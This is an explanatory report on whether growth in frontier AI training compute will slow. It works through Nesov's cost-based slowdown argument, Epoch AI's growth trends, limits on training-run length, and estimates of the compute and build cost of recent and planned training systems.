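# Will growth in frontier AI training compute slow? Financing, costs, number formats and the price of computing

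## What is frontier training compute, and what makes it grow?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train one AI model. A model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. More compute allows a larger model, more data or both, and models trained with more compute have generally performed better. "Frontier" models are the largest and most capable at a given date. Their training compute has grown roughly 12-fold every two years.

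In *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued that this pace cannot last beyond the decade unless AI starts to earn far more money. His argument uses some units, one formula and a little arithmetic about growth.

### Units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives the example 3.5 × 7.1. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Many writers use "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed, which are easy to confuse. For a run of a few months, the two numbers differ by a factor of several million. Totals are large enough to need scientific notation, in which 1e15 means 1 followed by 15 zeros.

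Training happens in stages. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest, teaches a model to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding it when it solves a problem correctly. Sources differ on what they include in total training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, includes pretraining in the total and records later fine-tuning in a separate column, according to its *Estimation*. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also count the computing that developers use to generate synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Nesov's projections concern pretraining.

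A training system is the set of connected chips, with their buildings and power supply, on which a developer trains one large model. Its size is often given in gigawatts of IT power, the electricity that reaches the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, draws up to 700 watts, but by Epoch AI's figures an eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. A system of 100,000 H100s takes about 0.13 gigawatts of IT power, and overheads add about 8 percent in an efficient facility. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* equates one gigawatt with the demand of roughly a million US homes.

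Gigawatts are a poor guide to compute across chip generations. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running thread of brief posts, puts the power use of Nvidia's GB200 chips at 2 kilowatts each, including all overheads, and each is 2.5 times as fast as the older H100. On those figures, a gigawatt of GB200s performs about 1.7 times as many operations per second as a gigawatt of H100s.

Price-performance is the peak FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* uses the same measure. The figure depends on whether the price covers the chip or the whole data center, and on the number format (a format with fewer bits per number runs faster but rounds more coarsely). Nesov estimates that the whole system costs about $45,000 per H100. At 1e15 FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format, that comes to 22 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Counting only the servers, at the $33,800 per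 chip that Nesov cites from a reference design, would give 30 billion and overstate price-performance by about a third.

### The identity

Four quantities determine training compute:

**training compute = money spent on the system × peak FLOP/s per dollar × utilization × training time**

Multiplying the first two quantities gives the system's peak speed. Multiplying that by utilization, the share of the peak that the run uses, gives the working speed, and multiplying the working speed by the time in seconds gives the total training compute. This relation is true by definition, so people disagree only about how the four quantities will change.

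A system of 100,000 H100s, at 1e15 FLOP/s each, has a peak speed of 1e20 FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilization it performs 4e19 FLOP/s, so a run of 3.5 months, or about 9.2 million seconds, takes about 3.7e26 FLOP. Calculating from cost gives the same peak speed, since $4.5 billion at 22 billion FLOP/s per dollar buys 1e20 FLOP/s. Nesov makes the same assumptions about utilization and time, and rounds to about 3e26 FLOP for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which xAI and OpenAI pretrained in 2024.

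Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a second way to estimate the total, using the size of the model and the amount of training text rather than the hardware. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes about two operations per parameter on the way through the model, and about four more on the way back, when the training software computes how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. By this rule, 3.7e26 FLOP would train a one-trillion-parameter model on about 60 trillion tokens.

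Developers of frontier models now rarely publish the inputs to either method, and estimates of training compute are very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals extend by a factor of three in each direction for its best-documented estimates, and by a factor of 31 for its most speculative ones, such as the one for GPT-4.

Utilization has the least room to grow of the four quantities. Chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and few workloads divide perfectly among thousands of processors. Epoch AI puts the typical rate for large runs at 30 to 50 percent. A developer at 40 percent could make a one-time gain of at most 2.5 times by reaching 100 percent, which nobody expects. Among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had data, utilization grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year.

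Training time has more room to increase, and longer runs have contributed to compute growth, but a run that occupies a system for years delays the product and ends on outdated chips. Sustained growth must therefore come mostly from higher spending and better price-performance.

"Money spent on the system" means the cost of building it, which is far more than the cost of one run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing for a current frontier run at about $500 million, while the system in the example above costs $4 to 5 billion. A run costs less because it occupies the system for only a few months, and the developer uses the system for other work afterwards. The cost of the system matters more for whether spending can keep rising, because somebody has to pay for the whole system before the first run can start.

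### Comparing rates of growth

Sources give growth as a factor over one or two years, as a doubling time, or in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Each year's growth multiplies the previous year's, so the yearly factor is the square root of the two-year factor. Growth of 12 times in two years is about 3.5 times a year, not 6. For a four-year factor, the yearly factor is the fourth root. Nesov puts the growth in a frontier training system's FLOP/s at about 160 times between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55 times a year.

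| Growth per year | Growth over two years | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 2× | 25 months | 6.8 years |
| 1.5× | 2.25× | 21 months | 5.7 years |
| 2.45× | 6× | 9 months | 2.6 years |
| 3.5× | 12× | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 5× | 25× | 5 months | 1.4 years |

The bottom row matches the rate Epoch AI reports for frontier language models since 2020, so the measured pace depends somewhat on who measures it and what they include.

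Since the identity is a product, its growth factors multiply too. If a developer doubles its spending and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much speed, compute triples. Epoch AI split the growth of training compute since 2018 slightly differently and found that hardware speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of runs by 1.53. The three multiply to 3.65, but training compute measured directly grew by a factor of 4.17 a year. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data, because many models lack one or more of the three figures.

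*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) estimates the growth of investment by dividing compute growth of 5 times a year by hardware improvement of 1.4 times a year, which gives 3.57 times a year. This method attributes all compute growth that doesn't come from better hardware to investment, including growth from longer training runs. The result is close to Nesov's 3.55 only by coincidence, because 3.57 is a growth rate for money and 3.55 is a growth rate for compute.

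Three different growth rates are also easy to confuse because all are near 1.4 times a year. Moore's law, in its usual form, is the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, or grows 1.41 times a year. Epoch AI's figure for growth in hardware speed is also 1.41, and common estimates of growth in price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys, are close to 1.4. If a chip gets 1.4 times faster but its price rises by the same factor, a dollar buys no more computing than before.

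Comparing the *speed* of two exponential trends takes logarithms. Suppose something grows by a factor *g* each year. The time it needs to grow by some total factor *M* is

**years = log(*M*) / log(*g*)**

If two trends grow by yearly factors *g*₁ and *g*₂, the second takes log(*g*₁) / log(*g*₂) times as long as the first to reach any given multiple *M*. The natural logarithm of 3.5 is 1.25 and that of 1.4 is 0.34, so growth of 1.4 times a year takes about 3.7 times as long as growth of 3.5 times a year. Neither the ratio of the yearly factors (2.5) nor the ratio of the yearly increases, 250 percent and 40 percent (about 6), gives the difference in waiting time. Nesov's example is a 2,000-fold increase, which takes six years at the recent pace and about 22 at 1.4 times a year.

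Logarithms also give a fair way to divide the growth among its factors. In Epoch AI's breakdown, more chips account for about 41 percent of the growth, longer runs for 33 percent and faster hardware for 27 percent.

### The claim about a slowdown

Nesov argues that training compute has grown so quickly mainly because developers have spent more on each training system, and that this spending has a ceiling. In a shorter version of the argument, he estimates that every two years the cost of a frontier system has risen about 6 times and price-performance about 2.2 times, which together account for nearly all of a roughly 14-fold rise in compute. If costs kept rising at that rate, a single system would cost about $150 billion in 2028, which he calls borderline plausible, and $900 billion in 2030, which he thinks AI companies could not pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.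 If spending stopped rising, he argues, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, about 2.2 times every two years.

Measured in logarithms, rising cost accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in that version, so growth would be 3.3 times slower without it. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the figure at 3.7. Most of the difference comes from price-performance, which grows 1.4 times a year in one post and nearly 1.5 times in the other. Small differences in that rate change the result considerably because the calculation divides by its logarithm.

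The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same general argument as Nesov, but without the arithmetic. It says that if large investments fail to bring in revenue, companies may cut them back, which would substantially slow the growth of training compute.

How much of the claim holds depends mainly on how high spending can go, which depends on what AI earns. It also depends on whether spending then stays flat. A commenter on Nesov's post proposed estimating compute growth from the supply of chips instead of from money. His method multiplies hardware efficiency per unit of chip area, world production of AI chips, the share of those chips used in one training run, and training time. He guessed that after the boom, efficiency would grow 1.2 times a year and production 1.3 times, with no further rise in the share, for a total of about 1.56 times a year. Nesov replied that the largest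 companies would keep getting richer, and agreed that spending growth of 1.1 times a year, on top of 1.4 for price-performance, was roughly plausible as a long-run average. The two methods then give nearly the same growth rate, a slowdown of about three times. However, Nesov expected a crash in the early 2030s and a recovery from a lower base rather than smooth growth.

Price-performance could also improve more slowly or more quickly than its trend. Another commenter noted that chip designers pay for research out of sales, so flat spending on chips might slow their improvement. Nesov conceded that the slowdown would be worse if price-performance stalled, and said he used the figure of 1.4 times a year as an anchor for prediction and wasn't confident of it. Price-performance could instead beat the trend if Nvidia's large profit margins shrank or developers moved to lower-precision number formats,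 but these would be one-time gains. Nesov put the avoidable margin on chips at no more than 60 percent of a system's cost. At 1.4 times a year, removing all of it would save less than three of the 22 years. If the saving came before 2030, more of the growth would fall in the boom years, which would sharpen the contrast with the following decades.

The identity does not measure how good the resulting model is. Better training methods can get more from the same number of operations, so a slowdown in compute need not slow capability equally. Nesov's forecast also assumes that AI brings no transformative commercial success and that training methods see no breakthrough. He wrote that he did not particularly expect this but could not confidently rule it out.

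## How fast has training compute grown, and is it already slowing?

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (25 every two years). Nesov counts the chips in the largest training systems and finds growth by a factor of about 3.5 a year between 2022 and 2026 (12.6 every two years). Longer training runs explain most of the gap, because they use more compute on the same hardware. It is harder to tell whether growth has slowed since about 2024, because the companies with the largest models no longer publish enough to calculate how much compute they used.

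### Epoch AI's estimates for individual models

Epoch AI bases its main trend on language models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against publication date, and the slope gives the growth rate, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times a year. Its dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, shows a roughly 10,000-fold increase since 2020. At 5 times a year, that increase takes 5.7 years, so the line probably ends around the start of 2026 and includes few, if any, of that year's models.

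A longer study by Epoch AI, with data up to May 2024, shows that the estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. It compared a steady exponential with a trend that changes slope, one that jumps, and one in which growth keeps accelerating. For the ten largest AI models of any kind, the steady exponential gave growth in training compute of 5.3 times a year since 2010, but a trend that slowed to about 4.2 times a year around 2018 fitted better. Training compute for the ten largest language models grew much faster until around mid-2020, because they started small and were catching up with other kinds of AI, and then slowed to about 5 times a year. For notable language models, it grew 9.5 times a year from 2017 to 2024.

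So Epoch AI has already found two slowdowns in this record, and rapid growth continued after both.

Growth rates barely change if the frontier means the top 5 or the top 15 models instead of the top 10. Including two Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, has a much larger effect, cutting the growth rate after 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI left out both systems, which used most of their compute to simulate games, as untypical of modern AI.

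The study also shows that a recent change in the growth rate would be hard to detect. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4 times a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 11.8. A little over two years of data is too little to clearly distinguish growth at a third of the old rate from growth at more than double it.

### Nesov's count of the largest systems

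Nesov multiplies the number of chips in a system by the peak speed of each chip in BF16. *Slowdown After 2028* gives three systems, two years apart:

| Year | Chips | FLOP/s per chip | FLOP/s of the system | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 A100s | 0.3e15 | 7.2e18 | |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100s | 1e15 | 1e20 | 14× |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell packages | 2.5e15 | 1.1e21 | 11× |

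OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the first system. The third system is the Abilene site in Texas, which Crusoe and Oracle are building for OpenAI. A Blackwell package contains two Nvidia chips and counts as one GPU. Growth would be 3.4 times a year with 400,000 packages at Abilene and 3.6 times a year with 500,000, so the range makes little difference.

The last row was a forecast when Nesov wrote it in 2025. Separate data on data centers support the general pace. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year. A company can use all of that capacity for one training run or split it among many jobs.

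### Why the two rates differ

Nesov assumes every run is the same length, so his series includes no growth from longer runs. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Multiplying 3.55 by 1.4 gives about 5.

The agreement is partly luck. The growth rates for chip numbers and chip speed since 2018 in Epoch AI's breakdown imply that the combined speed of the hardware grew only 2.4 times a year, or 5.7-fold over two years. That is less than half of Nesov's figure. The breakdown reaches back four years further and covers many models, whereas Nesov picked the largest system of each generation. Epoch AI found that the number of chips contributed more to growth among the top 5 models than among the top 10, which fits with the largest systems having grown faster than the rest.

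Number formats also account for some of the difference. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second in FP8, an 8-bit format, as in BF16. If developers moved from BF16 to FP8 during Nesov's four years, the switch contributed a factor of two, or about 1.2 times a year. That gain is included in a count of operations but not in a measure of BF16 speed. Combining it with the effect of longer runs gives growth of 5.9 times a year, near the top of Epoch AI's interval.

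Measured growth depends much less on the starting date here than in Epoch AI's longer study. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-3 (May 2020) took 3e23 FLOP to train and GPT-4 (March 2023) took 2.1e25, an increase of about 4.5 times a year. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6e26 FLOP, an increase of 5 times a year from GPT-4. The largest known run was therefore still on Epoch AI's trend at the start of 2025.

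### Longer training runs

Longer training runs account for about a third of compute growth in Epoch AI's breakdown. On its later figures, the share is about a fifth, measured in logarithms, with run length growing by a factor of 1.4 a year and compute by a factor of 5.

This source of growth has an economic limit. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on a fixed date and must choose when to start training. Starting earlier gives more time, but it commits the developer to older chips and older training methods, while a rival who starts later gets more computing per dollar and needs less of it for the same result. If price-performance grows at a continuous rate *h* and training methods improve at a rate *a*, the useful compute from a run of length *L* is proportional to

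***L* × e^(−(*h* + *a*)*L*)**

which is largest when *L* = 1/(*h* + *a*). Epoch AI assumes that price-performance grows 1.35 times a year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year. The natural logarithms of these are 0.30 and 1.10, so the best length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. That is also Epoch AI's median, with a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

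The curve is fairly flat near its peak. A one-year run produces only about 6 percent less useful compute than the optimum, but an 18-month run produces 30 percent less and a two-year run less than half as much. Lengthening a run from 3.5 months to 8.6 multiplies the number of operations by 2.5 but raises useful compute by only about 36 percent, because the developer has to start earlier, with worse chips and methods.

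Epoch AI estimated from the run lengths of 38 models that frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. It left out the growth of training budgets, which would favor shorter runs, reasoning that developers can add newly bought chips during a run.

If runs stop getting longer and nothing else makes up for it, compute growth falls from 5 times a year to 3.6, and growth over two years falls from 25 times to about 13. Epoch AI's trend would then match Nesov's, even if the systems themselves kept growing at the same rate. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, either by building larger sites or by spreading one run over several sites. OpenAI has done the latter. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than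 one cluster could supply.

The limit depends mostly on how quickly training methods improve. If hardware kept getting cheaper but methods stopped improving, the same formula would give an optimal run of more than three years. In the comments on his post, Nesov expected runs to lengthen once systems grow more slowly and methods stabilize. Longer runs would soften a slowdown for a few years, but a run can only be lengthened so far before the model is out of date.

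### GPT-5 and the move to reinforcement learning

The clearest sign of slowing came from OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold from each whole-numbered GPT model to the next, which would have put GPT-5 at roughly 2e27 FLOP. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5.

Post-training, the stage after pretraining, explains this. Developers increasingly do it by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at problems. Until 2024 most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, then made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers use about a tenth as much compute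 for pretraining with no loss of performance, though it calls this a rough figure based on limited data.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods at the scale of GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Post-training a large model takes more experiments and more practice problems, and competitors were gaining on OpenAI, especially Anthropic in programming.

Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. The total compute used to develop GPT-5 was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to final training runs and customer use, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained in remarks quoted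 in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a company wants to know its methods work before it commits to a long and expensive run.

A shortage of hardware does not explain the smaller runs. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data center could do more than 20 such runs a month by December 2025. Over 3.5 months, that is about 1.5e27 FLOP, three times the compute of the largest run known at the time, xAI's Grok 4 (about 5e26 FLOP).

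But companies also need chips to run their models for customers. In a May 2026 newsletter listed in *AI scaling*, Epoch AI estimated that demand for model output was rising much faster than the supply of computing to produce it. A company's training compute can grow more slowly than its total computing if it uses a larger share to serve customers, or faster for a while if it shifts chips back to training.

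Post-training only temporarily reduced the need for larger training runs. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months, and any large increase after that would make the whole run much larger. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. That prediction seems to have been right, since Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run to date.

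### Has pretraining stalled?

The philosopher Toby Ord separates three questions that arguments about a slowdown often conflate: whether scaling laws hold, how fast developers are increasing training compute, and how much practical benefit each tenfold increase brings. Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error falls as developers add compute, data or parameters, and Ord thinks they may well hold. But he also thinks the annual increase in pretraining compute has dropped from more than 10 times to less than 3 times, and that each tenfold increase brings less benefit than it used to, perhaps because models have already learned from all the good books and only poorer text remains.

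His evidence is mainly about the models that companies chose to sell. Almost three years after GPT-4, he noted, OpenAI's leading model had used only about twice GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI had released GPT-4.5, trained with about ten times GPT-4's compute, but soon withdrew it. xAI had used still more compute and ended up with roughly the fifth-best model. Epoch AI also found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the compute of the very largest models kept growing about fivefold a year.

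Ord's earlier rate of more than 10 times a year is too high a baseline for the frontier in this decade. It resembles the growth of language models before mid-2020, when they were still catching up. Compute grew about 4.5 times a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a drop to 3 would be much milder than he suggests. But his lower figure, if anything, overstates OpenAI's growth, since a doubling in three years is only 1.26 times a year.

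Ord also attributes the stall in pretraining partly to companies being unable to afford to serve very large models to customers. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) explains this constraint. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and a model that does not fit on one server must pass each token through several in turn, which is slow. Nesov estimates that the compute available for 2024 models would have suited a model of about 4.2 trillion parameters, but the servers of the time could run only 1.1 to 1.3 trillion at an acceptable speed. Nvidia's next generation of equipment connected 72 GPUs in one rack and raised the limit to 20 trillion or more, about twice what he thinks the largest models of 2026 need.

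If that is right, much of the stall in 2023 and 2024 came from a bottleneck that no longer exists, so the stall would be a poor guide to the rest of the decade. But the estimate depends on Nesov's assumptions about acceptable speed and model design. It also has no bearing on Ord's point about declining value, since a company able to train and serve a larger model may still find the improvement too small to justify the cost.

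### Estimates for the models of 2026

There is little public evidence on how much compute the newest models took to train. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 1e25 FLOP, the latest of them from 2025. It gives no compute figure for eight of the 33. It rates nine of its estimates as high-precision, none of them for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

For some models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. It fits a curve to the scores and known compute of other models, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the model's score. When tested on models whose compute was known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method is particularly weak as evidence of a slowdown, because a model that scores higher thanks to better training methods looks as if it had used more compute. Estimates can also disagree widely. For GPT-4.5, Epoch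 AI lists 6.4e25 FLOP, while Nesov's hardware count gives about 3e26, nearly five times as much. The lower figure would make GPT-4.5's training compute only three times that of GPT-4.

*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* contains one of the few estimates for a closed model of 2026, and Nesov derived it entirely from hardware. He assumes three months of pretraining at 40 percent utilization, in FP8 from 2024 on:

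| Models of | Assumed hardware | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20,000 to 25,000 A100s | 2.1e25 | |
| 2024 | 32,000 H100s | 2e26 | 9.5× |
| 2025 | 100,000 H100s | 6e26 | 3× |
| 2026 | 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra chips | 1.3e27 | 2.2× |

He attributes the last figure to "probably Mythos 5", an Anthropic model, and possibly to GPT-5.5. Training compute grew 62-fold in three years, or 4 times a year. The switch to FP8 accounts for a factor of two, and without it the rate is 3.1 times a year. The yearly increases get smaller, at least partly because the first includes the whole gain from FP8.

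The 2026 figure is also only a third of the 4e27 FLOP that Nesov had expected a year earlier from a 2026 system, even though he now allows for a faster number format. Most of the difference arises because the earlier series dates a system by when it exists, while the later one dates a model by when it is released, usually after training on hardware from the year before. He now assigns a system on the scale of Abilene to the models of 2027, for which he expects a much larger increase in compute.

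GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, allows a rough check of Nesov's projection for the largest system of 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the model was trained on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). (The article calls them server racks, but one rack holds 72 GPUs.) Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Neither gave a total in FLOP. At 2.5e15 FLOP/s each, 100,000 GPUs have a peak speed of 2.5e20 FLOP/s, about a quarter of Nesov's figure.

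With Nesov's original assumptions of 3.5 months of training and 40 percent utilization, such a system performs about 9e26 FLOP in BF16, or 1.8e27 in FP8. That is 44 to 88 times GPT-4's compute after three and a half years, or growth of 2.9 to 3.6 times a year. Growth of 5 times a year would have given 280 times GPT-4's compute, or about 6e27 FLOP. Growth since Grok 3 would be even slower, at 1.5 to 2.4 times a year, because Astra would have used only two to four times as much compute 19 months later.

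On these numbers, the largest known runs have fallen behind Epoch AI's trend since early 2025. But the numbers are weak, because OpenAI gave only a minimum number of chips and did not say how long the run lasted. A run of eight months would more than double the total. Another company may also have trained a larger model without disclosing it. Growth since GPT-4 is still close to Nesov's 3.55 times a year if OpenAI trained in FP8, but clearly below it if OpenAI used BF16.

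The next run could settle much of this. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. If they are Blackwells, their combined speed would be 1e21 FLOP/s, the bottom of the range Nesov gave for Abilene in 2026. A model trained on them would probably not appear before 2027.

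## What does a frontier training system cost, and what would the next ones cost?

The largest training systems of 2026 cost about $30 to 40 billion each. Nesov calculates that if costs kept growing as they did from 2024 to 2026, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The largest data centers now under construction for 2028 would cost roughly $60 to 110 billion each. These figures cover the cost of building a whole system, not of one training run.

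### Purchase cost, run cost and total computing bill

A system's purchase cost covers its chips and networking and, in most estimates, its buildings and power supply. The run cost is the share of the purchase cost charged to one training run, plus the cost of electricity. A developer's total computing bill is what it pays for computing in a year, including experiments and serving customers.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but the training run cost only $40 million. The paper charges a run for the value its chips lose during training. It assumes that chips lose 28 percent of their value each year because newer ones do more per dollar, so a three-month run uses up about 8 percent of their starting value. GPT-4's run cost only 5 percent of the purchase price, partly because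 the method also lowers the chips' value for the time since they went on sale.

GPT-6 Astra's training system would also cost far more to build than to use for one run. The 100,000 Blackwell GPUs that OpenAI gave as a minimum need about 200 megawatts. At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the figure in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the system would cost $7.6 billion to build. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt, including electricity, upkeep, financing and the wear on chips and buildings. At that rate, a 3.5-month run would cost about $500 million and an eight-month run $1.1 billion. The shorter run would cost about $760 million if the chips stay useful for three years, and about $410 million if they stay useful for seven. Epoch AI estimated that the run for Grok 4, released in 2025, cost $490 million.

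Final training runs account for a small part of spending on research computing. Of the $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024, only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The share was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes only 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, but their figure covers a single model, not a company's whole research program.

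Total spending on computing is also growing quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its spending has roughly quadrupled each year, and OpenAI's has roughly tripled. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, which is 45 to 100 times the estimated cost of the Astra run. Much of this money goes to serving customers rather than training.

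Training costs are growing 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, which does not define "training costs". The term most likely refers to the cost of a training run, because the estimates in Epoch AI's database combine electricity with a share of the hardware cost, according to Dror Poleg, who charts them on his site *Old/New*. The growth rate is also close to the 3.57 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues calculated for investment.

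Purchase costs have grown more slowly than the cost of training runs, because lengthening a run raises its cost but not the price of the system. Run costs have grown 3.5 times a year, and dividing out the 1.4 times a year by which runs have lengthened leaves about 2.5 times a year for purchase costs. Cottier and colleagues found the same rate directly, from 40 estimates of purchase cost going back to 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.1 to 3. Mistakenly applying the 3.5 rate to purchase costs would put the price of a $4.5 billion system of 2024 at about $8 trillion in 2030, more than ten times Nesov's figure.

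The highest recorded cost of a training run has grown more slowly than Epoch AI's rate. By July 2026 it was about ten times the cost of GPT-4's run, according to Poleg, which works out to doubling each year. However, the database has cost estimates for only some models and may be missing the most expensive ones.

### Nesov's projection

*Slowdown After 2028* starts from the $4 to 5 billion cost of the 2024 system with 100,000 H100s. A rack of 72 Blackwell packages costs about $4 million, or $55,000 per package, so Abilene would cost $22 to 28 billion. Both prices include networking, buildings and power supply.

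The peak speed of the largest system rose 11-fold between 2024 and 2026, while its cost rose about 5.5-fold, from $4.5 billion to $25 billion. Each dollar therefore bought about twice as much speed, 45 billion FLOP/s instead of 22 billion. If OpenAI and its partners had spent only $4.5 billion on the new system, it would have been about twice as fast as the old one.

Nesov then assumes that the cost keeps rising 5.5-fold every two years, or about 2.35-fold a year. This gives $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

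The growth rate is based on two systems, and GPT-4's provides a third data point. Cottier and colleagues put its hardware at $800 million, so the cost rose 5.6-fold to $4.5 billion over the two years before 2024, almost the same as the later increase. But their figure leaves out buildings, which makes the two increases look more alike than they were. If buildings and power supply made up a third of the total, as they do in recent estimates, GPT-4's system cost nearly $1.2 billion and the increase was 3.8-fold.

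Small differences in the starting prices also greatly change the later ones. If the price rises from $5 billion to $22 billion, repeating that 4.4-fold increase gives $97 billion in 2028 and about $430 billion in 2030. If it rises from $4 billion to $28 billion, repeating that 7-fold increase gives $196 billion in 2028 and $1.4 trillion in 2030.

Epoch AI found slower cost growth in a broader set of systems. In its study of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, the hardware cost of the leading ones doubled every year. At that rate, the largest could cost as much as $200 billion within a few years, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center*. Doubling Nesov's $4.5 billion every year gives $72 billion in 2028 and $288 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is little more than a third of his, although the yearly growth factors, 2 and 2.35, are close.

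### The cost of one gigawatt

Estimates for a one-gigawatt data center range from $35 billion to $60 billion. In the comments on his post, Nesov quotes figures from SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry: about $22 billion for Nvidia's equipment, $34 billion for all IT equipment, and $50 billion once buildings and infrastructure are included. Epoch AI's total is lower, at $38 billion, but is split in almost the same proportions, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works.

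The broker Bernstein estimated in late 2025 that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $35 billion, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein put the cost of a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips at $5.9 million, of which $3.4 million is for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. Nvidia had given a figure of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, which Bernstein thought probably referred to later generations of chips.

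Some of the differences come from how each source defines a gigawatt. Epoch AI earlier published a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Its current estimate is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which includes other computing equipment and is 1.14 times the server power. Dividing 44 by 1.14 gives 38.6, so the estimate has barely changed. Per gigawatt of total facility power, which also includes cooling, the cost is typically $30 billion.

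The chairman of the server manufacturer Foxconn put the cost of a data center using Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, at up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. A one-gigawatt site would hold 3,557 racks costing about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion in total.

| Estimate | Computing equipment | Everything else | Total per gigawatt |
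|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, GB200 | $20bn | $15bn | $35bn |
| Epoch AI, all chips | $26bn | $12bn | $38bn |
| SemiAnalysis, Nvidia systems | $34bn | $16bn | $50bn |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin | $32bn | $15bn | $47bn |

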